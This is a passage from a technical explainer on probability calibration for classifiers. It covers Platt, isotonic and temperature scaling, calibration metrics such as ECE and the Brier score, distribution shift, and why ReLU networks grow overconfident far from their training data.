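The slides on Platt's chapter list two objections to this method: the scores often aren't Gaussian, and the probability isn't monotone. Rüping, in *A Simple Method For Estimating Conditional Probabilities For SVMs*, explains why one might require a monotone curve: small changes rarely flip the class of an input far from the boundary, so a larger score should mean a more reliable prediction. Platt also had an empirical reason for using a sigmoid, since the density of each class seemed to fall off exponentially in the score distributions he plotted. If the positive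 density is proportional to e^(αs) and the negative density to e^(−βs) over some range, their ratio is proportional to e^((α+β)s). The log-odds are then linear in s, so the probability is a sigmoid function of s over that range.

Neither side has much evidence about the far tail. The downward turn is correct if the tails are Gaussian, but it wouldn't make the classifier cautious about remote inputs, because the classifier would end up nearly certain of the other class.

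Within the range of the data, the quadratic can improve on a straight line. Berta and colleagues fitted calibrators to seven kinds of model on 104 two-class tabular datasets, with three splits of each, for a total of 2,184 experiments. A straight line with an offset, which is Platt's form applied to log-odds, lowered the average test loss by 0.0154. A quadratic lowered it by 0.0181, with the advantage appearing when there were many calibration examples. They fitted the quadratic directly to the labels, as Platt did with the sigmoid, so it can be useful even when the scores aren't Gaussian.

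*Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) notes that the scores of very flexible SVMs, which can bend the boundary into almost any shape, tend to cluster around 1 and −1 wherever the true probability isn't close to 0 or 1. This matches the ideal score under hinge loss, which is +1 or −1 whatever the exact odds. One score then covers many probabilities, so any sigmoid will fit poorly unless the problem is very easy.

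Rüping reasoned that scores beyond the margin are unreliable as a measure of probability, since their order doesn't affect the hinge loss. He tried a much cruder rule. For a score s between −1 and 1, the probability is (1 + s)/2, but it can't go above the share of positives among examples scoring over 1, or below the share among those scoring under −1. On 11 datasets, with linear SVMs, this rule had a mean squared error of 0.0933, compared with 0.0912 for Platt scaling. With a more flexible kind of SVM, the gap was wider, at 0.0904 compared with 0.0770. So for linear SVMs, a curve that goes flat at the margin did almost as well as one that rises toward 1. Tests on familiar inputs provide little evidence about which curve is better far from the training data.

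### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the sigmoid and assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Among all such functions, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the held-out labels. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) names pool-adjacent-violators as the standard algorithm. The algorithm sorts the labels from lowest to highest score, then averages neighbouring values wherever a higher one comes before a lower one, repeating until the values never decrease.

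Suppose ten held-out examples, from the lowest score to the highest, have the labels

0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.

The third label is higher than the two after it, so these three pool to 1/3. The final 0 is lower than the four 1s before it, so these five pool to 0.8. The result is a staircase with steps at 0, 1/3 and 0.8.

The data don't determine the output beyond the highest score, and the usual convention is to extend the last step. Every input farther out on that side then gets 0.8, so its confidence is capped but doesn't fall with distance. A single label can remove this cap, because the top step is at exactly 1 whenever the highest-scoring held-out example is positive. If the last label here were 1 instead of 0, every input beyond the highest score would get a confidence of 1.

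That is normal for a good classifier. With 500 held-out examples from each class of the two-Gaussian example, the rightmost member of the left class would typically lie near x₁ = 2. All the held-out examples to its right would be positive, so isotonic regression would assign a probability of exactly 1 beyond that point, although the true posterior at x₁ = 2 is 0.98. Inputs far from the data would reach certainty sooner than with the plain sigmoid.

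A probability of exactly 1 or 0 has an infinite logistic loss if it is wrong. This happened in some of Berta and colleagues' experiments, where isotonic regression raised the average loss by 0.0909 but improved the squared error. Its flat steps also turn different scores into ties, which can change the AUROC slightly. scikit-learn recommends isotonic regression for more than about 1,000 calibration examples, because it can correct any monotone distortion but overfits small samples.

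### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the scores by a positive number T, the temperature, before the sigmoid or softmax. With two classes, it is Platt scaling with A = −1/T and B = 0. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard remedy for overconfident networks. The statistician David Cox had used the same factor in 1958 to test whether probabilities "vary too much" or not enough, according to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026).

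In the two-Gaussian example, the classifier reaches 99.9% confidence at x₁ = 3.45, where the log-odds are ln 999, or about 6.9. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 2 moves that point to x₁ = 6.9.

| Temperature | Confidence at (1, 0) | Confidence at (10, 0) | Confidence reaches 0.999 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | x₁ = 3.45 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.99995 | x₁ = 6.9 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | x₁ = 17.3 |
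| 10 | 0.55 | 0.88 | x₁ = 34.5 |

A temperature of 10 lowers the confidence at (10, 0) to the original confidence at (1, 0), but it also lowers the confidence at (1, 0) to 0.55. At (100, 0), the confidence is still only about two billionths below 1. At any finite temperature, confidence approaches 1 as the input moves farther out along this line. An infinite temperature would prevent this, but it would also make the confidence 0.5 everywhere.

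This classifier's probabilities were correct at the start, so a temperature fitted on enough held-out data would be 1. Temperature scaling helps when the weight vector has grown too long. If overtraining had stretched w from (2, 0) to (4, 0), the confidence would reach 99.9% at x₁ = 1.73, and a fitted temperature of 2 would restore the original probabilities exactly.

Temperature scaling chooses T to minimize the logistic loss on the held-out examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that this loss is convex in 1/T, with a single minimum if the classifier makes at least one mistake on those examples. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every prediction toward certainty. Certainty would be right for a perfect classifier, but the absence of mistakes more likely means that the calibration set was too small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either requiring T to be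 at least 1, so that calibration can never raise the confidence, or smoothing the problem slightly.

The method works well on familiar data. When Guo and colleagues applied it to a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy (the ECE) fell from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 5.0% for isotonic regression. They assumed the training, calibration and test data all came from the same distribution.

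The table compares what the three calibrators do as the score of a linear classifier increases.

| Calibrator | Inside the fitted range | Just beyond it | At infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | A sigmoid with fitted slope and offset | Keeps rising along the same sigmoid | 1 |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase that follows the held-out frequencies | Stays at the last step | Still the last step, which is 1 if the top-scoring held-out example is positive |
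| Temperature scaling | The original sigmoid, stretched by a factor of T | Keeps rising along the stretched sigmoid | 1 |

### More than two classes

With several classes, softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of −98, −99 and −100. Unusually low logits for every class might be a sign that an input belongs to none of them, but softmax discards this information before any calibration of the probabilities begins.

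Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes for each input, so it never changes a prediction. But with three or more classes, it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. For example, at a temperature of 1, an input with logits 4, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.965, and one with logits 3, 0 and −20 has a confidence of 0.953. At a temperature of 2, their confidences are 0.79 and 0.82, because the higher temperature raises the probabilities of two other classes for the first input but effectively only one for the second. The AUROC for OOD detection can therefore change, even though the reordering doesn't depend on distance from the data. Far from the data, confidence still tends to 1 at any finite temperature, barring ties.

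The binary methods extend to several classes by calibrating each class against all the others and dividing the results by their sum. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, warn that this division can spoil the calibration of the separate probabilities. It can also hide the fact that no class looks plausible. If three separate calibrators give an input probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the first class has a confidence of 0.83 after the division.

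Another option is to fit a new softmax regression on top of the logits z, replacing them with Wz + b. Guo and colleagues called this matrix scaling, or vector scaling if W is diagonal, which gives each class only its own slope and offset. A full matrix for 100 classes has 10,100 parameters, and on the CIFAR-100 network it overfitted so badly that the ECE rose to 25.5%.

Berta and colleagues made matrix scaling usable by applying temperature scaling first and then penalizing departures from it, with a smaller penalty when there are more calibration examples. In 1,365 experiments on tabular data, this lowered the average test loss by 0.0210, compared with 0.0148 for temperature scaling alone. Matrix scaling without the penalties raised the loss by 0.0642. The extra flexibility doesn't help with inputs far from the training data. If the logits z are linear in the features, so is Wz + b, and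 the result is still a linear classifier followed by a softmax.

*Beta calibration*, a two-class method with three parameters, also bends the curve only near the boundary. It sets the new log-odds to a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c, where p is the original probability. When the original score s is high, ln p is close to zero and −ln(1 − p) is close to s, so the new log-odds nearly follow the straight line bs + c. If b is positive, confidence still approaches 1 as s grows.

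### What calibration repairs

A calibrator g works if, among all inputs given a probability of 0.8, 80% are positive, and likewise for every other probability. This happens when g(s) equals the share of positives among inputs with score s. That share depends on the distribution of inputs, so the guarantee holds for inputs distributed like the held-out data. It holds on average over all such inputs given the same probability.

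Within these limits, calibration can correct a slope that is too steep, as with the overtrained classifier, or too shallow. It can also correct an offset. Suppose someone speeds up training by keeping only one in ten negative examples. The fitted odds for the positive class are then ten times too high, and subtracting ln 10, or about 2.3, from every score corrects them.

Platt scaling can do this exactly if it works on the log-odds. Some implementations feed it probabilities instead, and then it can fail. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* proves that, with probabilities as input, it can't properly calibrate even a perfect model. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) adds that the sigmoid shape pushes probabilities away from the middle and so can't correct overconfidence. With log-odds as input, a slope below 1 pulls probabilities towards the middle, which is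 how temperature scaling corrects overconfidence.

Calibration can't correct weights that point in the wrong direction. In the two-Gaussian example, turning the boundary by 45 degrees makes the score proportional to x₁ + x₂ and lowers accuracy from 84% to 76%. A perfect calibrator for this score gives log-odds of x₁ + x₂, and its probabilities match the true frequencies at every score, but it can't recover the lost accuracy. At (0, 50), where the exact posterior is 0.5, the calibrated log-odds are 50, so the classifier is practically certain. It is still perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs, because they almost never include such a point.

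To give (1, 0) and (1, 50) different confidences, a calibrator needs an input besides the score. *CaliPPer* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance from the training data. It calibrates models that predict whether an immune receptor will bind to a given target, often one absent from training. It uses labelled examples to estimate how trustworthy positive and negative predictions are at each distance, and moves the probability towards the overall share of positives where both kinds of prediction become uninformative.

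The correction varies with distance from the training data, so it can reorder inputs. The AUROC for separating binders from non-binders rose by up to 0.20 on unseen targets, and it improved in 22 of 30 combinations of model and independent test set. But for the T-cell receptor models, it fell by about 0.003 on average for the inputs nearest the training data. Fitting the correction curves also requires labelled examples at a range of distances, which ordinary held-out data may not provide.

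## How is calibration measured, and what can a good result hide?

Held-out data contains few inputs far from the training data, which affects calibration tests as well as calibrators. A classifier can be badly wrong about these inputs and still get an excellent calibration result, partly because of how people measure calibration and partly because of what calibration means.

### The definition

Let f(X) be the probability that a classifier gives to the positive class for a random input X, and let Y be the true label, 1 or 0. The classifier is calibrated if

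P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every probability p that it outputs. As in the previous section, this means that a fraction p of the inputs given probability p are positive. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, require this "almost surely", which means that the equation may fail on inputs whose total probability is zero.

Calibration is defined for a particular distribution of inputs and labels. The two-Gaussian classifier is calibrated when the classes are equally common. If the right-hand class becomes nine times as common as the left, 90% of the inputs assigned a probability of 0.5 are positive, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

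A classifier's errors barely affect its average calibration if they occur only where inputs are very rare. Suppose we change the two-Gaussian classifier to give the opposite answer, with the same confidence, everywhere beyond x₁ = 6. It is now nearly always wrong there, but only about one input in 7 million lies that far to the right, so the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency rises from zero to 0.00000014. A test set of a million inputs would have about a 13% chance of including any of the affected inputs.

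### Reliability diagrams and the ECE

With more than two classes, researchers most often check only the predicted class. Among predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which covers 82 measures, describes this as the weakest of three definitions. Class-wise calibration applies the two-class condition to each class, and full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once.

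A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. The points lie near the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If bin b holds n_b of the N predictions, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|.

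Suppose that, of the 20 familiar inputs from the first section, the classifier is right on seven of the eight with confidence 0.95, all seven with 0.88, two of the four with 0.73, and the one with 0.55. Grouping the inputs by confidence into three bins of equal width gives the following.

| Confidence bin | Inputs | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
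| 0.67–0.83 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 15 | 0.917 | 0.933 | 0.016 |

The ECE is 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.23 + 0.75 × 0.016, or about 0.08.

### What the bins do to the result

The same 20 predictions have an ECE of 0.01 with a single bin and 0.14 with a separate bin for each confidence value. In the single bin, the classifier's overconfidence at 0.95 and 0.73 almost cancels its underconfidence at 0.88 and 0.55. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example of a bin in which half the inputs receive a probability of 0.35 and half receive 0.65, while the true rate is 0.5 for both halves. The bin's gap is zero, but every probability is off by 0.15. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) warns that such cancellation makes it hard to tell whether a lower ECE reflects better calibration.

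Narrower bins reduce cancellation but leave fewer inputs in each, so chance affects the result more. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. In the three bins above, a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same 20 confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.10 from chance alone, so the measured 0.08 is no evidence of miscalibration.

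No estimation method removes the problem entirely. Chatterjee and Barber give a lower bound on the error in estimating the squared version of the ECE, which averages squared gaps. If a classifier's outputs cover some interval around 0.5, then for any estimator there is a distribution of inputs and labels on which the estimator's average answer is off by 0.125 or very nearly that, however large the test set. In these bad cases, the true frequency jumps up and down between neighbouring probabilities, which rarely happens with real classifiers.

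Squared expected calibration error (ECE) can be estimated without bins. The method sorts the test inputs by predicted probability, computes each input's error (label minus probability), multiplies each error by the next one in the list, and averages the products. If the probabilities are too high over some stretch, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign, so their products are positive on average. If the classifier is calibrated, the products average to zero. The expected result never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it approaches that value as the test set grows.

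Errors can also cancel between inputs with the same confidence, and better estimation can't prevent this. A classifier might always report 0.6 and predict cat and dog equally often. If it is right every time it predicts cat and one time in five when it predicts dog, its accuracy is 60% and its ECE is zero, although its confidence is off by 0.4 for each predicted class. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) includes an example with the same two figures and recommends checking each predicted class separately.

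The groups could also be regions of the input space. A classifier can be overconfident in a remote region and underconfident in a familiar one by just enough to compensate. The standard diagram can't show this because it contains only confidences and outcomes. Lane describes a diagram that splits each confidence bin into two input regions, chosen to make their accuracies as different as possible.

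### Proper scoring rules

A classifier can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) while ignoring its input. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart.

The Brier score and the log loss penalize this. For two classes, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability of the positive class and y is the label. The log loss is the average of −ln p over the probabilities given to the true classes, as in logistic regression. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that no other probability has a lower expected score than the true one. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score of an answer p is

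q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. The absolute error |p − y| is not proper. If q = 0.7, its expected value is 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for an answer of 1, so it rewards exaggeration.

The table compares three classifiers for the two-Gaussian problem, all perfectly calibrated.

| Classifier | ECE | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
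| Always 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Boundary turned by 45 degrees, then calibrated | 0 | 76% | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Exact posterior | 0 | 84% | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The Brier score is the sum of the squared ECE and the refinement error. The refinement error is the uncertainty that would remain if we replaced every predicted probability with the true frequency among the inputs that receive it. Only the refinement error differs between these three classifiers.

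A low Brier score can therefore come from a classifier that separates the classes well but is poorly calibrated. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out that this ambiguity disappears when we compare calibrators for the same classifier. A calibrator works only on the classifier's output, so it can't lower the refinement error, and any improvement in the Brier score must come from calibration. In their benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, calibrators that sort probabilities into bins did well on a 15-bin ECE but often made the Brier score worse than it was before calibration.

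Huang and colleagues are more sceptical of using proper scores to fit calibrators. A proper score's guarantee applies to its expected value, and they argue that minimizing the score on a finite sample can overfit and leave calibration errors of unknown size.

### When 1% of inputs are remote

Suppose that 1% of the inputs a classifier meets in use are remote, that its confidence on them is close to 1, and that it is right about half of them. On the other 99% it is perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is

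0.01 × |0.5 − 1| = 0.005.

This is less than half the 1.3% that Guo and colleagues reached on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling, which counts as a very good result. The ECE is the same whether or not the remote inputs have a bin to themselves, because calibrated inputs in the same bin add nothing to the gap. Underconfidence on other inputs in the bin can even lower the ECE. If half of all inputs are familiar ones in the top bin, and the classifier is underconfident on them by one percentage point, they cancel the remote errors exactly. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly notes that averaging within bins can leave a single wildly wrong prediction with little effect on the ECE.

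By contrast, the log loss for a wrong prediction grows with the score. It is about 20 for a score of 20 and 200 for a score of 200. The table assumes that the other 99% of inputs come from the two-Gaussian problem and that the classifier uses the exact posterior for them.

| Size of the remote inputs' scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remote inputs | 0 | 0.112 | 0.36 |
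| 20 | 0.005 | 0.116 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.116 | 1.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.116 | 10.35 |

For a linear classifier, the log loss of a confident mistake grows in proportion to its distance from the decision boundary. The ECE and the Brier score barely change because no single prediction can add more than 1 to either sum. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score because the log loss can be infinite. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) also lists the log loss's emphasis on extreme probabilities as a drawback. Preferring the Brier score is reasonable for ranking calibrators on familiar data, but it gives up the sensitivity that would expose confident mistakes on the remote 1% of points.

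The log loss helps only if the test set includes remote inputs with labels. Even then, an ECE of 0.005 is hard to detect, because with 1,000 test inputs in ten equally full bins, chance alone would give the exact posterior an ECE of about 0.02. Collecting remote inputs on purpose and measuring them separately is more informative, and in this example would give an ECE of 0.5. None of these measures applies to an input with no correct class, such as a chest X-ray shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. For such inputs, Ovadia and colleagues reported only how confident the predictions were.

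### Calibration when the inputs change

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration under distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from the training data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, and tested them on pictures distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also trained a network to predict clicks on online ads from the Criteo dataset, then replaced some category values with random ones. Temperature scaling used only undistorted held-out data. The ensemble averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

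| Median ECE under shift | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

On the images, temperature scaling still helped, but much less as the distortion grew. On the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 tests, its ECE was at least 0.18, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary network and 0.11 for the ensemble. On the advertisements, it did more harm than good. A temperature that suits the original data won't necessarily suit the shifted data, because accuracy and confidence can fall by different amounts.

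All of these networks date from 2019 or earlier. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer ImageNet classifiers with extensive pretraining and found that they tend to be underconfident on ordinary pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling lowered to 0.016. As the pictures became more distorted, the newer models' ECE fell even without calibration, because their predictions got worse and their accuracy dropped towards their overly low confidence.

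Calibration removed that accidental safety margin. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer models, by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest. The pattern may also depend on pretraining with similar pictures. When Hekler and colleagues retrained models on photographs of skin lesions, the ECE rose with distortion, as it had in the older networks.

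Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more natural shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a different way of staining tissue. For single models, the most effective step was to add photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary examples. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including mammograms, which look nothing like the textures.

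Adding textures often worsened calibration on unshifted data, though. With temperature scaling, this is probably because the textures raise the single temperature, which lowers confidence on every input, including familiar ones. For ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration under shift too. Roschewitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the temperature for each input according to its distance from training examples in feature space. This helped substantially on mammograms, made some calibrators worse on tissue slides and had little effect on many of the other tasks.

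### Whose label counts as correct?

A calibration result also depends on the labels. Most datasets give each input a single label, often the majority vote of several people. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that temperature scaling can improve calibration measured against the majority vote while worsening it measured against those people's individual labels.

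The simplest case has three clusters of points in the plane. Annotators all agree on the outer two. In the middle cluster, 70% choose one class and 30% another, so the majority label is always the first. A small network trained on the majority labels had an ECE of 3.25% against those labels and 6.26% against labels drawn from individual annotators. Temperature scaling, fitted to the majority labels, gave a temperature of 0.62, which raises confidence. ECE then fell to 1.11% against the majority labels but rose to 9.64% against the individual labels. The majority labels leave out the 30% disagreement in the middle cluster, so a calibrator that fits them well becomes too confident about what any one annotator would say.

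In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured the effect on two datasets that record real human disagreement. One has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test picture. The other, ChaosNLI, has 100 judgments per pair of sentences on whether one follows from the other. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the spread of human answers, then scored both against the spread. The temperature fitted to the spread did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, improving the Brier score by an average of 0.003 on pictures and 0.079 on sentences. Some of the gap on sentences may come from the choice of examples, because ChaosNLI concentrates on ambiguous ones and the single-label temperature was fitted on a separate validation set. The models were also right only 50–53% of the time on the half of ChaosNLI with the largest gaps.

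Either target can be appropriate, depending on the use. A hospital that acts on a panel's verdict needs to know how often the classifier agrees with the majority, while a patient who will see one doctor may care more about how often it agrees with a randomly chosen expert. Calibrating for the second purpose doesn't always require several annotations per example. In the experiments of Tao and colleagues, fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen annotation per example worked as well as fitting it to the full spread of answers.

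## Do deep networks have the same problem, and can training remove it?

The last layer of a deep network classifier is a linear classifier applied to features computed by the earlier layers, so it can have the same problem. Keeping those features within a limited range would reduce the problem, but networks built from ReLU functions generally don't do this. Moving an input far enough in almost any direction therefore brings their confidence close to 1. Training can lower the confidence over large areas, but it can't stop the confidence from approaching 1 at still greater distances unless the network's design also changes.

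### A network made of linear pieces

A typical network alternates between multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix and adding a constant vector, and applying a simple non-linear function to each number separately. One such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

For a given input, each ReLU is either on, which multiplies its number by 1, or off, which multiplies it by 0. As long as this on/off pattern stays the same, the whole network is linear, and its logits are Vx + a for a fixed matrix V and vector a. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N patterns, and therefore finitely many regions. Some of these regions must extend to infinity, because finitely many bounded regions can't fill an unbounded space. Hein and colleagues point out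 that the same holds for networks with convolutions, skip connections, and max or average pooling.

A small network with one feature shows what the pieces do. Let the score be

s(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, −x) − 3·max(0, x − 2).

The score rises by 2 per unit to a peak of 4 at x = 2, then falls by 1 per unit. A linear classifier couldn't follow this kind of bend when the left-hand class was twice as wide as the right. The score returns to 0 at x = 6, where the confidence is 0.5, and keeps falling because there are no more bends. At x = 10 the confidence in the left-hand class is 0.98, and at x = 20 it is within a millionth of 1.

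### Why the confidence tends to 1

Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Suppose that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x, multiplying x by a growing number α makes the softmax probability of one class tend to 1. The proof follows the ray from the origin through x:

1. The ray eventually stays in one region. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray can't leave a region and re-enter it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray runs out of new ones to enter.
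2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. Let k* be the class with the largest v_k·x.
3. A tie between classes j and k would require (v_j − v_k)·x = 0. The rows differ, so this is true only on a hyperplane, and almost every direction avoids all such hyperplanes.
4. The probability of class k* is 1 / (1 + Σ e^(α(v_j − v_k*)·x + a_j − a_k*)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Every number that multiplies α is negative, so the sum shrinks to zero.

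The last three steps are the same as in the argument for a linear classifier. Only the first step is specific to networks, and it holds however the network is trained. As with a linear classifier, temperature scaling slows the approach to the limit but doesn't change it.

The condition on the rows excludes regions where two logits rise at exactly the same rate. With two classes, this means the score can't be flat. The network max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) violates the condition. Its score rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 between x = −1 and x = 1, and is exactly zero elsewhere, so its confidence far from the origin is 0.5. This depends on the slopes 1, −2 and 1 cancelling exactly. If training produced −1.99 instead of −2, the score to the right would be 0.01x, and the confidence would pass 0.99 at about x = 460.

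Hein and colleagues call identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. That is probably right in practice, but with a second layer, the exception can survive small changes to the weights. The network max(0, 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)) computes the same tent function, and its score stays flat outside the tent after such changes because its last ReLU is off there. A real layer may have hundreds of ReLUs, and all of them would have to be off in the same direction to keep the score flat this way. Hein and colleagues left open how training could enforce a flat score in every unbounded region.

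### Brighter and brighter noise

To see how far out the effect begins, Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and multiplied the pixel values by an increasing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They repeated this 10,000 times for networks trained on each of four datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (the photographs of house numbers mentioned earlier).

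| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Scaling an image far enough always produced high confidence, as the theorem predicts. But most of the scaled images aren't valid, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. When the researchers set every value above 1 to 1, almost all of the images still got more than 95% confidence (last column).

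The theorem doesn't explain this result, since clipping moves an image off the ray. At a factor of 28.1, about 96% of the values in a noise image end up at the maximum, so the clipped image is nearly white with scattered dark specks. No house-number image looks like this. The experiment shows that keeping pixel values within their limits doesn't prevent a network from being confident on meaningless images.

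An attacker can search for such inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) gave an early demonstration, with "fooling images" that people can't recognize but networks classify with high confidence. This is a security problem for any system that accepts an input because the classifier is confident about it. Hein and colleagues ran a similar search starting from noise images. By changing each pixel value by at most 0.3, they raised the average confidence to 1.000 (to three decimals) on all four datasets.

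### Uncertainty that stops changing

Inputs can also be extreme in only one feature, such as a laboratory value in a patient's record. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) studies what happens when one feature grows and the others stay fixed. The input again ends up in a single region. If that region's matrix V has no zero entries, the predicted probabilities converge to fixed values. If the entries for the growing feature also differ between classes, one probability tends to 1.

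The softmax output barely changes once the logits are far apart, so a warning system based on confidence can't distinguish a remote input from one ten times as far away.

Ulmer and Cinà extended the result to groups of networks and to other measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the average prediction and the disagreement between networks. Suppose five networks are each nearly certain about an input far from the data, but three choose one class and two choose the other. The average probability of the majority class is then about 0.6, and it stays there as the input moves further away. That may be low enough to flag the input as uncertain, but the average depends on how the networks happen to split.

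Exceptions occur along decision boundaries that run parallel to the growing feature, where the prediction doesn't depend on that feature. In one of the paper's two-dimensional examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points lay in regions where V had a zero entry. The paper also leaves open whether the proof extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in language models. GELU behaves like ReLU for large inputs, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent the growth.

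### Training on noise

Although the limit at infinity is fixed, training can lower the confidence over any finite area. The simplest way is to also train the network on unfamiliar inputs and penalize confident predictions on them. Hein and colleagues used noise images, which they made by drawing random pixels or shuffling the pixels of training images, then blurring the result to give it some smooth structure.

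Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises confident predictions on them. The penalty is the logarithm of the highest class probability, which is smallest when all K classes get 1/K. The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), extends this to the neighbourhood of each noise image. A 40-step search changes each pixel value by up to 0.3, looking for the image with the highest confidence, and the penalty applies to the image it finds.

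The table gives the mean maximum confidence (MMC) of three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

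With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.10. Networks trained with CEDA reached it on ordinary noise, but small changes to the noise could still produce images that they classified with almost full confidence. ACET removed most of this remaining overconfidence. Neither method increased the error rate on images like the training data, and both also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, which were not in the training data.

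Neither helped on CIFAR-100 or the classrooms. Hein and colleagues suggest that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a similar structure to the familiar ones. For a network trained on house numbers, by contrast, ACET cut the MMC on the classrooms from 0.72 to 0.15. For the digit classifier, the MMC on handwritten letters fell only from 0.82 to 0.75. Some of that confidence is reasonable, because a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero.

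ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so scaling their inputs could make them confident. The median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 on house numbers, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The digit classifier needed a factor of 3 × 10¹⁵, which no real image could approach. After clipping, the share of images above 95% confidence fell to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and to zero for CIFAR-100 and the digits, but remained 50.2% for house numbers.

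### Training on real outliers

Noise is easy to make but resembles few of the inputs that a classifier is likely to meet. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used large collections of real images and text instead. Salehi and colleagues point out that neighbouring fields developed much the same idea under other names, such as background modelling. Outlier Exposure adds a second term to the usual loss:

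average of −ln p_y over training examples + λ · average of −(1/K) Σ ln p_k over outliers.

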